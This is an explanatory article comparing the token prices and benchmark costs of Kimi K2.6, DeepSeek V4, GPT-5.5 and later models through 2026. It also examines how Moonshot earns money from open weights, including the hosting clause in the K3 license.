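GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 came out within days of K2.6. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gives GPT-5.5's prices as of April 23, and Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) gives prices for DeepSeek's two V4 models as of April 24. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and V4 Flash has 284 billion.

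The last two columns show what two earlier examples would cost at these prices: a 200-token summary of the lawyer's 70,000-token contract, and the 40-call programming session with perfect caching.

| Model | New input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Contract summary | 40-call session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | $0.95 | $0.16 | $4.00 | $0.07 | $0.54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.145 | $3.48 | $0.12 | $0.56 |
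| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 | $0.028 | $0.28 | $0.01 | $0.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $0.50 (assumed) | $30.00 | $0.36 | $2.58 |

The cached price for GPT-5.5 assumes a 90% discount, which Artificial Analysis (2026) describes as usual in most of the industry.

K2.6 cost less than V4 Pro per input token and slightly more per output token. Without caching, V4 Pro was cheaper overall only when a job produced more than about 1.5 output tokens for every input token, as a short question with a long answer might. In the agent session, the two models cost almost the same.

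GPT-5.5 cost five times as much as K2.6 per new input token and seven and a half times as much per output token. But GPT-5.5 uses far fewer tokens for the same work, so these ratios overstate the difference in total cost.

### What the April tests cost

Artificial Analysis pays list prices to run each model through its Intelligence Index, so its cost for each model depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as the price per token. It published figures for most of these models in the week of K2.6's launch. The table includes two other proprietary models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

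| Model and effort setting | Score | Cost to run the index | Dollars per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, top effort | 60 | about $3,400 | $56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, top effort | 57 | $4,811 | $84 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 57 | about $1,200 | $21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | about $900 | $16 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | $948 | $18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, top effort | 52 | $1,071 | $21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, top effort | 47 | $113 | $2.40 |

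GPT-5.5 at top effort cost about $3,370, an estimate based on Artificial Analysis's report that it cost 30% less than Opus 4.7, which cost $4,811. A comparison from May put GPT-5.5 at about 12 times the cost of V4 Pro, which was $268 by then, giving a similar estimate of $3,200.

K2.6 cost 11% less than V4 Pro and scored two points higher. It also cost about 72% less than GPT-5.5 at top effort, but scored six points lower. GPT-5.5 was a closer match at medium effort, which makes it reason less. It then cost only about a quarter more than K2.6, a much smaller gap than the one between their list prices, and still scored three points higher.

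K2.6's 160 million reasoning tokens accounted for about $640, or 68%, of the $948 that Artificial Analysis spent testing it. The remaining $308 paid for the input and the final answers. K2.5 had cost $371 to test and scored 47. K2.6 scored seven points higher, but customers with similar work would have paid about two and a half times as much.

DeepSeek's models produced even more output tokens. V4 Pro's 190 million cost about $661, and V4 Flash's 240 million cost only $67.

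OpenAI doubled its token prices between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer tokens, so the tests cost only about 20% more (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). GPT-5.4 had used about 110 million reasoning tokens, so GPT-5.5 probably used roughly 66 million at top effort, well under half as many as K2.6.

### Why dollars per point can mislead

V4 Flash has the lowest cost per point in the table, but DeepSeek's older, weaker V3.2 would rank even better. It scored 42 and cost $71 to test, or $1.69 per point. By this ratio, V3.2 is ten times better value than K2.6, even for a customer whose work V3.2 can't do.

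Two models that each score 27 can't together do the work of one that scores 54, but the ratio counts points as if they were interchangeable. If the cheap model can't fix a bug, the low price of its attempt doesn't help.

Moving from V4 Flash to K2.6 added seven points to the index score for an extra $835, or about $119 per point. Moving from medium to top effort on GPT-5.5 added three points for roughly $2,200 more, or more than $700 per point. Whether either step is worth the money depends on how many more of the customer's own jobs would be completed. The index score can't be used to work that out, because it combines tests of physics, programming, office work and factual knowledge in a single number.

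### K2.6 and the Pareto frontier

On April 30, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) placed K2.6 on the Pareto frontier for intelligence and price, with V4 Pro just below it. A model is on this frontier if no other model is both cheaper and higher-scoring. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 57 for about $900, a higher score at a lower cost than K2.6's 54 for $948.

The two results almost certainly use different kinds of cost. The April 30 post says the leading open-weight models cost between a half and a sixth as much as the leading proprietary ones. That fits token prices, since K2.6's blended price is $0.70 per million tokens and Opus 4.7's is $3.85, five and a half times as much. It can't refer to the cost of running the tests, because K2.6 cost slightly more to test than Gemini.

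Token prices also explain V4 Pro's position. Its blended price in April was $0.80, so it was more expensive than K2.6 and scored lower.

K2.6 was therefore on the frontier for token prices but not for the cost of running the tests. Of the models in the table, only V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 at top effort were on the test-cost frontier. Test costs are more relevant to a customer with a fixed set of problems to solve, because the customer pays for every token the model uses.

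### DeepSeek's price cut

DeepSeek soon cut V4 Pro's price by 75% as a promotion, and in May it made the discount permanent. Chow's *DeepSeek V4 Pro tops global bang-for-buck ranking after 75% price cut* reports that this lowered the cost of running the index to $268. In April, V4 Pro had cost 13% more to test than K2.6. After the discount, it cost 72% less and scored only two points lower. Opus 4.7 cost about 19 times as much as V4 Pro.

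For agents, the cut was larger than 75%. DeepSeek's new list prices were $0.435 for new input, $0.87 for output and $0.003625 for cached input. The first two were a quarter of the April prices, but cached input was 97.5% cheaper. The 40-call session consists mostly of cached input, so its cost fell by 86%, from $0.56 to $0.08. It still cost $0.54 on K2.6.

The $268 figure doesn't seem to include this extra saving. It is a quarter of $1,071, to the nearest dollar, which suggests that Artificial Analysis priced all or nearly all input at the uncached rate. Its early figures therefore probably overstated the cost of agent work on every model with a cache discount, and on V4 Pro most of all.

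### Cost per task

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) began to report how cached input affected its costs. It also introduced version 4.1 of the index, which has longer and harder agent tasks, and a new measure called cost per task. At first, cost per task was the total cost of the tests divided by the number of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424* describes a later version of this measure, which calculates the average cost for each test and weights it by the test's share of the index.

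On version 4.1, V4 Pro scored 44 at $0.04 per task, K2.6 scored 43, and GPT-5.5 at top effort scored 55 at $0.99 per task. K2.6 had fallen behind V4 Pro, although neither model had changed. Scores were lower because the tests were harder, so K2.6's 43 in June can't be compared with its 54 in April.

GPT-5.5 now cost about 25 times as much as V4 Pro, up from 12 times in May. DeepSeek's prices had not changed since then, so the increase must come from the new tests and the way Artificial Analysis counted costs. The new agent tasks relied heavily on cached input, which cost almost nothing on V4 Pro.

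K2.6 probably cost about $0.30 per task, though the June announcement gave no figure. One piece of evidence is a July 31 chart that, according to Willison's blog (2026), shows V4 Flash costing about $0.028 per task and K2.6 and several similar models costing ten times more.

Token counts give nearly the same figure. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 166 million output tokens for K2.6 on version 4.1, which cost $664. Moonshot's newer K3 used 132 million, which cost $1,980, and averaged $0.94 per task. If their other costs differed in the same proportion, K2.6 cost about $0.32 per task. Both methods are rough, but K2.6 was clearly much more expensive than V4 Pro and much cheaper than GPT-5.5.

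Later scores and costs are listed below with the June ones. Only rows with the same index version are directly comparable.

| Date | Index version | Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 4.1 | GPT-5.5, top effort | 55 | $0.99 |
| June | 4.1 | V4 Pro, April release | 44 | $0.04 |
| June and July | 4.1 | Kimi K2.6 | 43 | about $0.30 (estimate) |
| July 31 | 4.1 | V4 Flash, July release | 50 | about $0.03 |
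| August | 4.1.1 | V4 Pro, April release | 45 | $0.05 |
| August | 4.1.1 | V4 Flash, July release | 52 | $0.11 |
| August | 4.1.1 | V4 Pro, August release | 53 | $0.25 |
| November | 5.0.1 | V4 Pro, August release | 23 | $1.77 |

The changes within version 4.1 are small. On July 30, Artificial Analysis made a change to its method that slightly raised every estimate, which may be why the April release of V4 Pro went from $0.04 to $0.05.

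Running V4 Flash on one task cost three cents. The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* mistakenly gave that as the cost of the whole suite. V4 Flash's July release generated about 206 million output tokens in the tests, and those alone cost $58.

### What a failed attempt costs

Cost per task is the cost of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Dividing it by the success rate gives the cost per completed task. If K2.6 costs $0.30 per attempt and succeeds 45% of the time, while GPT-5.5 costs $0.99 and succeeds 61% of the time, a completed task would cost about $0.67 with K2.6 and $1.62 with GPT-5.5. These success rates are close to the April results on Terminal-Bench Hard, a programming test on which Artificial Analysis measured 43% to 46% for the three leading open-weight models and 61% for GPT-5.5.

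K2.6: $0.30 ÷ 0.45 = $0.67 per completed task

GPT-5.5: $0.99 ÷ 0.61 = $1.62 per completed task

K2.6 is still much cheaper if a failure costs nothing beyond the tokens, but somebody usually has to notice the failure and deal with it. In every 100 attempts, K2.6 saves $69 but fails 16 more times, so it stops being cheaper once each failure costs more than about $4.30 to handle. That is a little over four minutes of work for a programmer who costs $60 an hour. K2.6 therefore made the most sense where software could check the result, for instance by running a program's tests.

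A small test by Composio, a company that sells tools for agents, shows that a failed task can be expensive. In *Kimi K2.6 vs. Claude Opus 4.7*, both models had to build a bounty board for a game similar to Minecraft and then connect it to Google Sheets. CodingFleet reports that K2.6 built the board for $0.39, compared with $3.59 for Opus 4.7. K2.6 then spent $5.03 trying to connect it to Google Sheets and failed, while Opus succeeded.

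CodingFleet says K2.6 used more than 135,000 tokens on the failed job. That number probably covers only output, because 135,000 output tokens would cost $0.54. Most of the rest of the $5.03 must have been spent on input, as the agent sent the growing conversation again with each new attempt.

Two jobs can't establish a success rate, but they give a sense of the risk. A programmer could always try K2.6 first and switch to Opus if it fails. If a success costs $0.39, a failure costs $5.03 and Opus always finishes the job for $3.59, K2.6 has to succeed at least 61% of the time for this to save money. If the programmer stops K2.6 after it has spent $1, a success rate of 24% is enough, so a spending limit could matter more than the price per token.

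### DeepSeek's August price rise

DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Flash on July 31 at the old price. Artificial Analysis gave it 50 points, six more than the April version of the much larger V4 Pro and seven more than K2.6. A new V4 Pro followed on August 13, when DeepSeek (2026) also announced that prices would change three days later.

The rise reversed most of the discount. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) reports that V4 Pro's output price rose from $0.87 to $3.96 at peak hours, and V4 Flash's from $0.28 to $1.32. DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably". Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) reports increases of up to 1,100%. V4 Pro's cached input price rose by that much, from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan per million tokens.

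DeepSeek charges half as much outside peak hours. *Models & Pricing* defines the peak as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays, which covers most of the working day in China. In New York in December, those hours run from 8 to 11 p.m. and from 1 to 5 a.m., so an American office pays the lower price throughout its working day.

The next table shows what each change did to the two example jobs on V4 Pro. K2.6's own prices stayed the same throughout.

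| Model and period | Contract summary | 40-call session |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro, April list price | $0.12 | $0.56 |
| V4 Pro, after the 75% cut | $0.03 | $0.08 |
| V4 Pro, since August 16, peak hours | $0.09 | $0.36 |
| V4 Pro, since August 16, other hours | $0.05 | $0.18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $0.07 | $0.54 |

After August, K2.6 was again cheaper than V4 Pro for reading a new document during Chinese office hours. V4 Pro remained cheaper for agents at all hours, because its cached input cost at most $0.044 per million tokens, compared with $0.16 for K2.6.

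The price rise also shows up in the test results. V4 Flash went from about $0.03 to $0.11 per task between July 31 and August, although the model hadn't changed. The new V4 Pro cost $0.25 per task, five times as much as the April release, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed*. But it scored eight points higher than that release and was probably still slightly cheaper than K2.6. The $0.25 appears to be based on peak prices, so a customer who worked at other hours would have paid about half.

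### Which model suited which work

V4 Flash was the natural choice for large volumes of simple text. It cost about a seventh as much as K2.6 for new input and a fourteenth as much for output. For a company with a million invoices to summarize, that saving would matter more than K2.6's seven-point lead on a test that includes research physics.

For agents doing office work, K2.6 had little or no advantage over DeepSeek's models. In Artificial Analysis's GDPval-AA benchmark, models prepare work such as presentations and analyses, and each model gets an Elo rating based on comparisons between pairs of results. In late April, GPT-5.5 had 1,785, V4 Pro 1,554, K2.6 1,484 and V4 Flash 1,388. By the usual Elo formula, human or model judges would prefer GPT-5.5's work to K2.6's about 85% of the time, and V4 Pro's to K2.6's about 60% of the time.

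K2.6's lead over V4 Flash then disappeared on a harder version of the test. K2.6 had a score of 1,190 in July, and the April release of V4 Flash had 1,189. With performance this close, K2.6's price of $0.54 per session is hard to justify against $0.08 for V4 Flash.

K2.6 had an advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro on this kind of work, even though Gemini scored higher overall and cost less to test. Gemini's rating in April was about 1,315. A company that wanted an agent to prepare slides could reasonably prefer K2.6.

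K2.6 also did well at declining questions it could not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions that a model may decline. The table gives rough estimates of the results for 100 such questions. They are based on the accuracy and hallucination rates from April or, where the firm did not publish a rate, on the scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
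| GPT-5.5, top effort | 57 | 37 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43 | 53 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37 | 60 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33 | 26 | 41 |

K2.6 gave the fewest correct answers, but also the fewest wrong ones. That suits a help desk that can pass a question to a person, because a confident wrong answer may do more harm than no answer. GPT-5.5 was better for someone who could easily check the answers and wanted as many correct ones as possible.

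For some jobs, one of the models was unusable regardless of price. DeepSeek's V4 Pro and the standard V4 Flash accept only text, so customers processing photographs or scanned receipts needed K2.6 or another model that reads images. A 500,000-token set of documents would fit in the million-token context window of either V4 model, but not in K2.6's.

GPT-5.5 was worth its price mainly for hard problems and for work where mistakes were expensive. It led on Terminal-Bench Hard and scored 27% on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, while the best open-weight models scored 4% to 12%.

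K2.6 was particularly weak on long projects, although its output cost little. On AA-Briefcase, a private test of extended office work, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K2.6 used an average of 42,000 output tokens over 54 turns, at an output cost of $0.17 per task. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6 (Reasoning) vs. Claude Opus 4.7 (Max)* lists ratings of 820 for K2.6 and 1,252 for Opus 4.7 on the test's latest version. At that gap, Opus would be expected to win about 92% of comparisons.

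### Where the three models stand in December 2026

Newer models have overtaken all three, and some cost less. This had begun by July, when Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) put Grok 4.5, from SpaceXAI, at 54 points and $0.31 per task. Grok 4.5 scored almost as high as GPT-5.5 at top effort and cost about the same as K2.6.

OpenAI also undercut K2.6 with a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 51 in July at $0.21 per task. At the end of that month, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. By August, Luna scored 52 at $0.05 per task, which was higher than K2.6's score at about a sixth of the cost. Customers could no longer assume that an open-weight model would be the cheap option. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models made up most of the Pareto frontier for cost per task.

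DeepSeek's API now runs the August version of V4 Pro. Outside hosts still offer the April release, but they had not matched DeepSeek's 75% price cut. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424* gives their median price at top effort as $1.50 for input and $3.20 for output, close to DeepSeek's original price. The blended price through these hosts is $0.71 per million tokens, almost the same as K2.6's. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731の知能、性能、料金の分析* recommends V4.1 Flash as the replacement for V4 Flash.

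The August version of V4 Pro scores only 23 on version 5.0.1 of the index and costs $1.77 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813の知能、性能、料金の分析*. Token prices are the same, so the sevenfold increase in cost since August comes from the new tests, which are harder and longer. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scores 46 on the current index.

K2.6 is still Moonshot's cheapest model per token, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*. K2.7 Code is next, with a blended price two cents higher, so programmers who have to leave K2.6 before the shutdown can switch to it for almost the same price.

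## How can Moonshot earn money from a model that others may host?

Moonshot earns money from K2.6 when customers use its API or buy a Kimi membership. When they use an outside host instead, the license doesn't entitle Moonshot to any payment. The company very probably kept this arrangement for K2.7 Code in June 2026. With Kimi K3 in July, it more than tripled its prices for new input and output and began requiring large hosts to sign a separate agreement.

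### Why hosts can undercut Moonshot

Moonshot has to recover the cost of training its models, while a host pays only to run them. A host can therefore charge less and still make a profit, as DeepInfra did with K2.6. If a software company that spends $10,000 a month on K2.6 through Moonshot's API switches to DeepInfra, Moonshot loses all of that revenue.

Chinese developers in general have this problem, because once they give away a model's weights, the money goes to whoever owns the servers. *免费的代价*, an analysis in the Chinese business publication 钛媒体, says that Chinese models handled more than 60% of the tokens on OpenRouter by mid-2026 but did not earn a matching share of revenue.

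Moonshot may still have had paid arrangements with partners such as Fireworks and Cloudflare, but the K2 licenses didn't oblige either host to pay.

### The case for releasing the weights

The first benefit of releasing the weights was attention. According to the blog Interconnected, the original Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that Moonshot decided to release the weights of later models. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of the company until programmers found that its open models were good and cheap for coding. Some of them presumably became paying customers, and the attention also helped with investors.

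Outside hosts also supply computing power that Moonshot lacks, because US export controls limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, says that releasing the weights lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have built. He also points out that Moonshot can keep selling API access and subscriptions after others start hosting its models.

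Some customers would never have bought from Moonshot directly. A hospital that won't send patient records to a Chinese company's servers can still run K2.6 on its own machines or use an American host. Moonshot loses no sale in that case, and more developers learn to work with its models.

Most of these explanations come from commentators. Moonshot has said little about its commercial reasons and did not respond when Krywko asked for comment. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists "Open Frontier Weights" among the model's main features, so the company clearly considers openness a selling point.

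### The case against

A developer that releases its weights loses sales immediately and benefits only indirectly. Interconnected describes selling access as the natural way to recover training costs but "far from proven", even for companies that keep their weights private. Recovering those costs is harder for a developer that lets others sell the same model.

Each new Kimi customer also adds to Moonshot's costs by using more computing power. 华尔街见闻's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, a report on Moonshot's plans to sell shares, contrasts model companies with traditional software companies, which can serve an extra customer for almost nothing. Growing sales don't leave Moonshot with much spare cash unless its prices are well above its running costs. Hosts can compete freely, which makes such prices harder to charge.

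Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made a broader objection on X. He warned that if open-weight models win out, the result could be "full AI communism", which he called a dystopian hellscape. Ball works for a competitor that keeps its best weights private. His objection is about the whole industry and doesn't show that releasing weights is a mistake for Moonshot, which had far less to lose than OpenAI when it began.

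### What Moonshot has earned

Moonshot's reported revenue grew quickly in 2026. The figures in the table are annualized, so they show what the company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| Period in 2026 | Annualized revenue | Newest Kimi model |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | More than $100 million | K2.5 |
| April | $200 million | K2.6 |
| Mid-June | More than $300 million | K2.7 Code |
| August | More than $1 billion | K3 |

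The March and June figures come from 华尔街见闻. *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) attributes the April figure to Bloomberg, though 钛媒体 dates the $200 million mark to May. *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot told investors about the August figure and hoped to reach $2 billion by the end of the year.

In June, Moonshot's revenue was running at $300 million a year, or about $25 million a month. According to 钛媒体's *Kimi估值升至315亿美元，ARR突破3亿美元*, more than 70% of revenue came from the API, which works out to at least $17.5 million a month. These figures are usually called "annual recurring revenue", which makes the income sound more secure than it is, because API customers can leave at any time.

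Annualized figures can also be much higher than the money a company has received. Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, reported an annualized $1.6 billion in August, but its revenue for the first half of the year was 954 million yuan, about $140 million.

Moonshot's revenue roughly tripled between March and mid-June, while anyone could host K2.5 and, from April, K2.6 without paying Moonshot. That didn't prevent growth, although Moonshot might have earned more with closed weights. The jump in August is harder to interpret because K3 was a better model, cost more per token and had a stricter license.

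These figures don't show whether Moonshot makes a profit. It raised more than $2 billion in May and more than $3.5 billion in July, so investors were supplying far more cash than customers were. According to 华尔街见闻, Moonshot confidentially applied for a Hong Kong listing in early September. Moonshot declined to comment.

### The July pause in new subscriptions

Moonshot had more demand than it could serve when K3 came out. On the evening of July 19, within three days of the launch, it stopped taking new subscribers, according to 钛媒体's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？*. The pause kept computing power for people who had already paid. Moonshot had reopened subscriptions by October 19, when it was offering the renamed plans to new customers.

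The pause is good evidence for Chan's argument about computing power. A host that serves a customer Moonshot has turned away takes no revenue from Moonshot. But outside hosts couldn't serve K3 to those customers that week, because Moonshot didn't release its weights until July 27. Hosts could serve K2.6 from the first day.

### Prices after K2.6

With K2.7 Code, Moonshot kept its rates for new input and output the same but raised the rate for cached input from $0.16 to $0.19 per million tokens. Cloudflare's *Moonshot AI Kimi K2.7 Code now available on Workers AI* lists the same increase. The last column shows the cost of the 40-call programming session with perfect caching.

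| Model and release month | New input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | 40-call session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2.6, April | $0.95 | $0.16 | $4.00 | $0.54 |
| K2.7 Code, June | $0.95 | $0.19 | $4.00 | $0.60 |
| K3, July | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $1.43 |
| K3.1 Pro, October | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $0.95 |

The session costs 10% more on K2.7 Code if both models write the same amount, but Cloudflare says K2.7 Code uses 30% fewer reasoning tokens. In the longer version of the session, K2.6 wrote an extra 2,000 reasoning tokens per call and the bill was $1.17. With 30% less of that reasoning, K2.7 Code's bill would be about $1.07.

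The change with K3 was much larger. The session costs 2.6 times as much as on K2.6, though Artificial Analysis found that K3 produces less output, which offsets some of the increase.

Part of the increase probably covers higher running costs. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with K2.6's 1 trillion. Reports differ on how many it uses for each token. *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026) gives about 50 billion, while *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026) gives about 104 billion for K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of the same model. Both figures are well above K2.6's 32 billion.

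K3 is also harder for customers to run themselves. Its 1.56-terabyte download doesn't fit in the memory of an eight-H200 server, which can run K2.6. Most customers will therefore need to pay a host, and K3's license lets Moonshot charge large hosts.

### How K3's hosting clause works

The K3 license from Moonshot AI still lets people download, modify and sell the model free of charge, with an exception for large companies in the hosting business. A company can work out whether it needs a separate agreement in three steps:

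1. Check whether the company or any affiliate runs a "Model as a Service" business. This means giving outsiders access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. Selling API access normally qualifies. Selling a finished product with a model built into particular features does not, and neither does merely forwarding requests to another host.
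2. Add up the revenue of the company and all its affiliates. The test is whether the total exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. Revenue from products that have nothing to do with AI counts too.
3. If the answer to both is yes, sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3, or a model derived from it, for any commercial purpose.

The third step covers more than hosting. Suppose a retailer earns billions from its shops and has a small subsidiary that sells API access to language models other than K3. The retailer would need an agreement to run K3 in its own shopping assistant, even though the assistant alone would not count as Model as a Service.

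There are two exemptions. Companies can use K3 internally as long as outsiders get no access to the model, its output or its capabilities. They can also use it through Moonshot's own products or a "certified inference partner" (a host Moonshot has approved).

K3's license also keeps the display requirement from K2.6's license, with the same thresholds, but the name to display is "Kimi K3". The display threshold is $20 million a month for one product, while the hosting threshold is $20 million a year for the whole group. The table compares the two licenses.

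| Case | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Host whose group earns $5 million a year | No payment or agreement | No payment or agreement |
| Host whose group earns $50 million a year | No payment or agreement | Agreement with Moonshot |
| Legal research tool earning $25 million a month, from a company with no hosting business | Display the name | Display the name, unless it uses Moonshot or a certified partner |
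| Bank's internal search tool | Probably no duty | No duty |

The display requirement in K2.6's license brings Moonshot publicity at best. The K3 clause lets Moonshot refuse a large host or set a price. Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

### What Moonshot asks large hosts to pay

The license doesn't set a fee. In August, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies still had to agree on the revenue split, access to data and how to audit the number of tokens sold. Auditing is difficult because a large cloud company may sell K3 as a small part of a discounted contract, as 钛媒体 points out, and must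 also protect its customers' data.

DoNews' *AI变天，Kimi怎么补齐“月之暗面”？* (2026) reports that K3 reached Amazon's platform on September 18 under a revenue-sharing deal. Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms, and the Chinese IT company Chinasoft announced one in July.

Moonshot might prefer a share of hosts' revenue to either free hosting or no hosting. Suppose customers pay a host $10,000 for K3, and running the model costs the host $5,000. A 30% share gives Moonshot $3,000 and leaves the host $2,000. If Moonshot had served the same customers at the same cost, it would have kept $5,000. Moonshot earns more by allowing hosting unless more than 60% of those sales would otherwise have gone to its own API. When Moonshot has no spare computing power, it couldn't have made those sales itself.

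The share also makes it difficult for hosts to undercut Moonshot. If the host cuts its price by 20%, it receives $8,000, pays Moonshot $2,400 and keeps $600 after running costs, compared with $3,000 under K2.6's license. Willison noted that OpenRouter offered K3 from seven providers on the day the weights came out and that most charged the same as Moonshot. That fits the example but is weak evidence, because several K2.6 hosts also matched Moonshot's prices without owing it anything.

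The agreements bring a political risk that K2.6's license largely avoids. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that US courts might not let the government ban the use of freely downloaded weights, because a download could count as an exempt transfer of information. The government could much more easily prohibit a contract with Moonshot. If it put Moonshot on a sanctions list, an American host might have to end its K3 agreement, while a host that had only downloaded K2.6 would have a better legal argument for continuing.

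US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might add Moonshot to a trade blacklist. US officials have accused the company of using Anthropic's Fable model to help create K3 and of acquiring Nvidia chips illegally. Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot cut its prices by a third with K3.1 Pro in October, to $2 for new input and $10 for output. It also introduced a "Highspeed" version at twice those rates. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) describes this version as two to three times faster. Cached input costs $0.20 on both versions, so the 40-call session costs only about 60% more on Highspeed, at $1.53.

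Competition probably explains the cut. DoNews writes that K3's bills had put it at a disadvantage, and in September Moonshot introduced K2.8 Preview at half K3's price. Franzen found DeepSeek and Xiaomi cheaper even after the October cut. A stricter license can limit competition from hosts of the same model, but customers can still switch to a different one.

Moonshot was again the model's only seller before releasing the weights, this time for about 12 days. K3 had an 11-day exclusive period and K2.6 had none. A delay gives Moonshot time to test the model with hosts, but it also lets the company keep all the revenue while interest is highest.

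The weights followed in early November. Moonshot probably kept the hosting clause or something close to it, since it had little reason to give up a share of its best model's revenue so soon after negotiating for one. But Moonshot owns K3.1 Pro and can choose different terms, so a host should check that model's license file rather than rely on K3's.

Moonshot is also trying to sell services that the weights don't include. On September 10 it announced a program with five systems integrators, companies that install and connect software for large organizations. In the program, engineers work directly with a customer to fit the AI to its business. A rival host could copy the model but would have to hire its own engineers to compete for that work.

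### How other Chinese developers charge

Not all Chinese developers have moved toward stricter licenses. Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash in August under the plain MIT License, which DeepSeek also uses for V4. MiniMax's license for M2.7 required written permission for any commercial use, according to BestHub. Its license for M3 is easier on small companies, which must display "Built with MiniMax M3" and send one notice. It also has a $20 million threshold, but this applies to the product's annual revenue, not the whole group's.

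Alibaba has kept some of its strongest Qwen models closed and sells access to them through its own cloud. It is also seeking revenue-sharing agreements with major users of a newer open model, according to the Reuters story.

钛媒体 attributes these choices to each company's main source of revenue. Zhipu earned 86.5% of its first-half revenue from its open platform and API, so it can treat free copies as advertising for its own service. A company that depends on outside hosts has to charge them. This explanation doesn't fit Moonshot very well, because its API also brought in more than 70% of its revenue in June.

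Computing power may be a better explanation. Zhipu served more than 500,000 people during a free test of GLM-5.3-Flash, while Moonshot had to turn away paying subscribers. If Moonshot can't serve everyone who wants K3, it has a stronger reason to earn money from the hosts that can.

### Do the K3 terms affect K2.6 users?

The K3 license covers only K3 and models derived from it, so it doesn't apply to K2.6. The K2 license grants its permissions to anyone who obtains a copy, as the text in AboutCode's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* shows, and a new license for a different model doesn't change the terms of copies Moonshot has already released. A cloud company with $1 billion in revenue can still sell access to K2.6 without Moonshot's agreement.

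A host that offers both K2.6 and K3 needs an agreement only for K3, though that agreement could include promises about other Kimi models. Hosts that replace K2.6 with K3 need to check the revenue test first. K2.7 Code is probably a safer replacement for a large host that doesn't want to negotiate. It came out a month before K3, and Interconnected describes the hosting requirement as new with K3.
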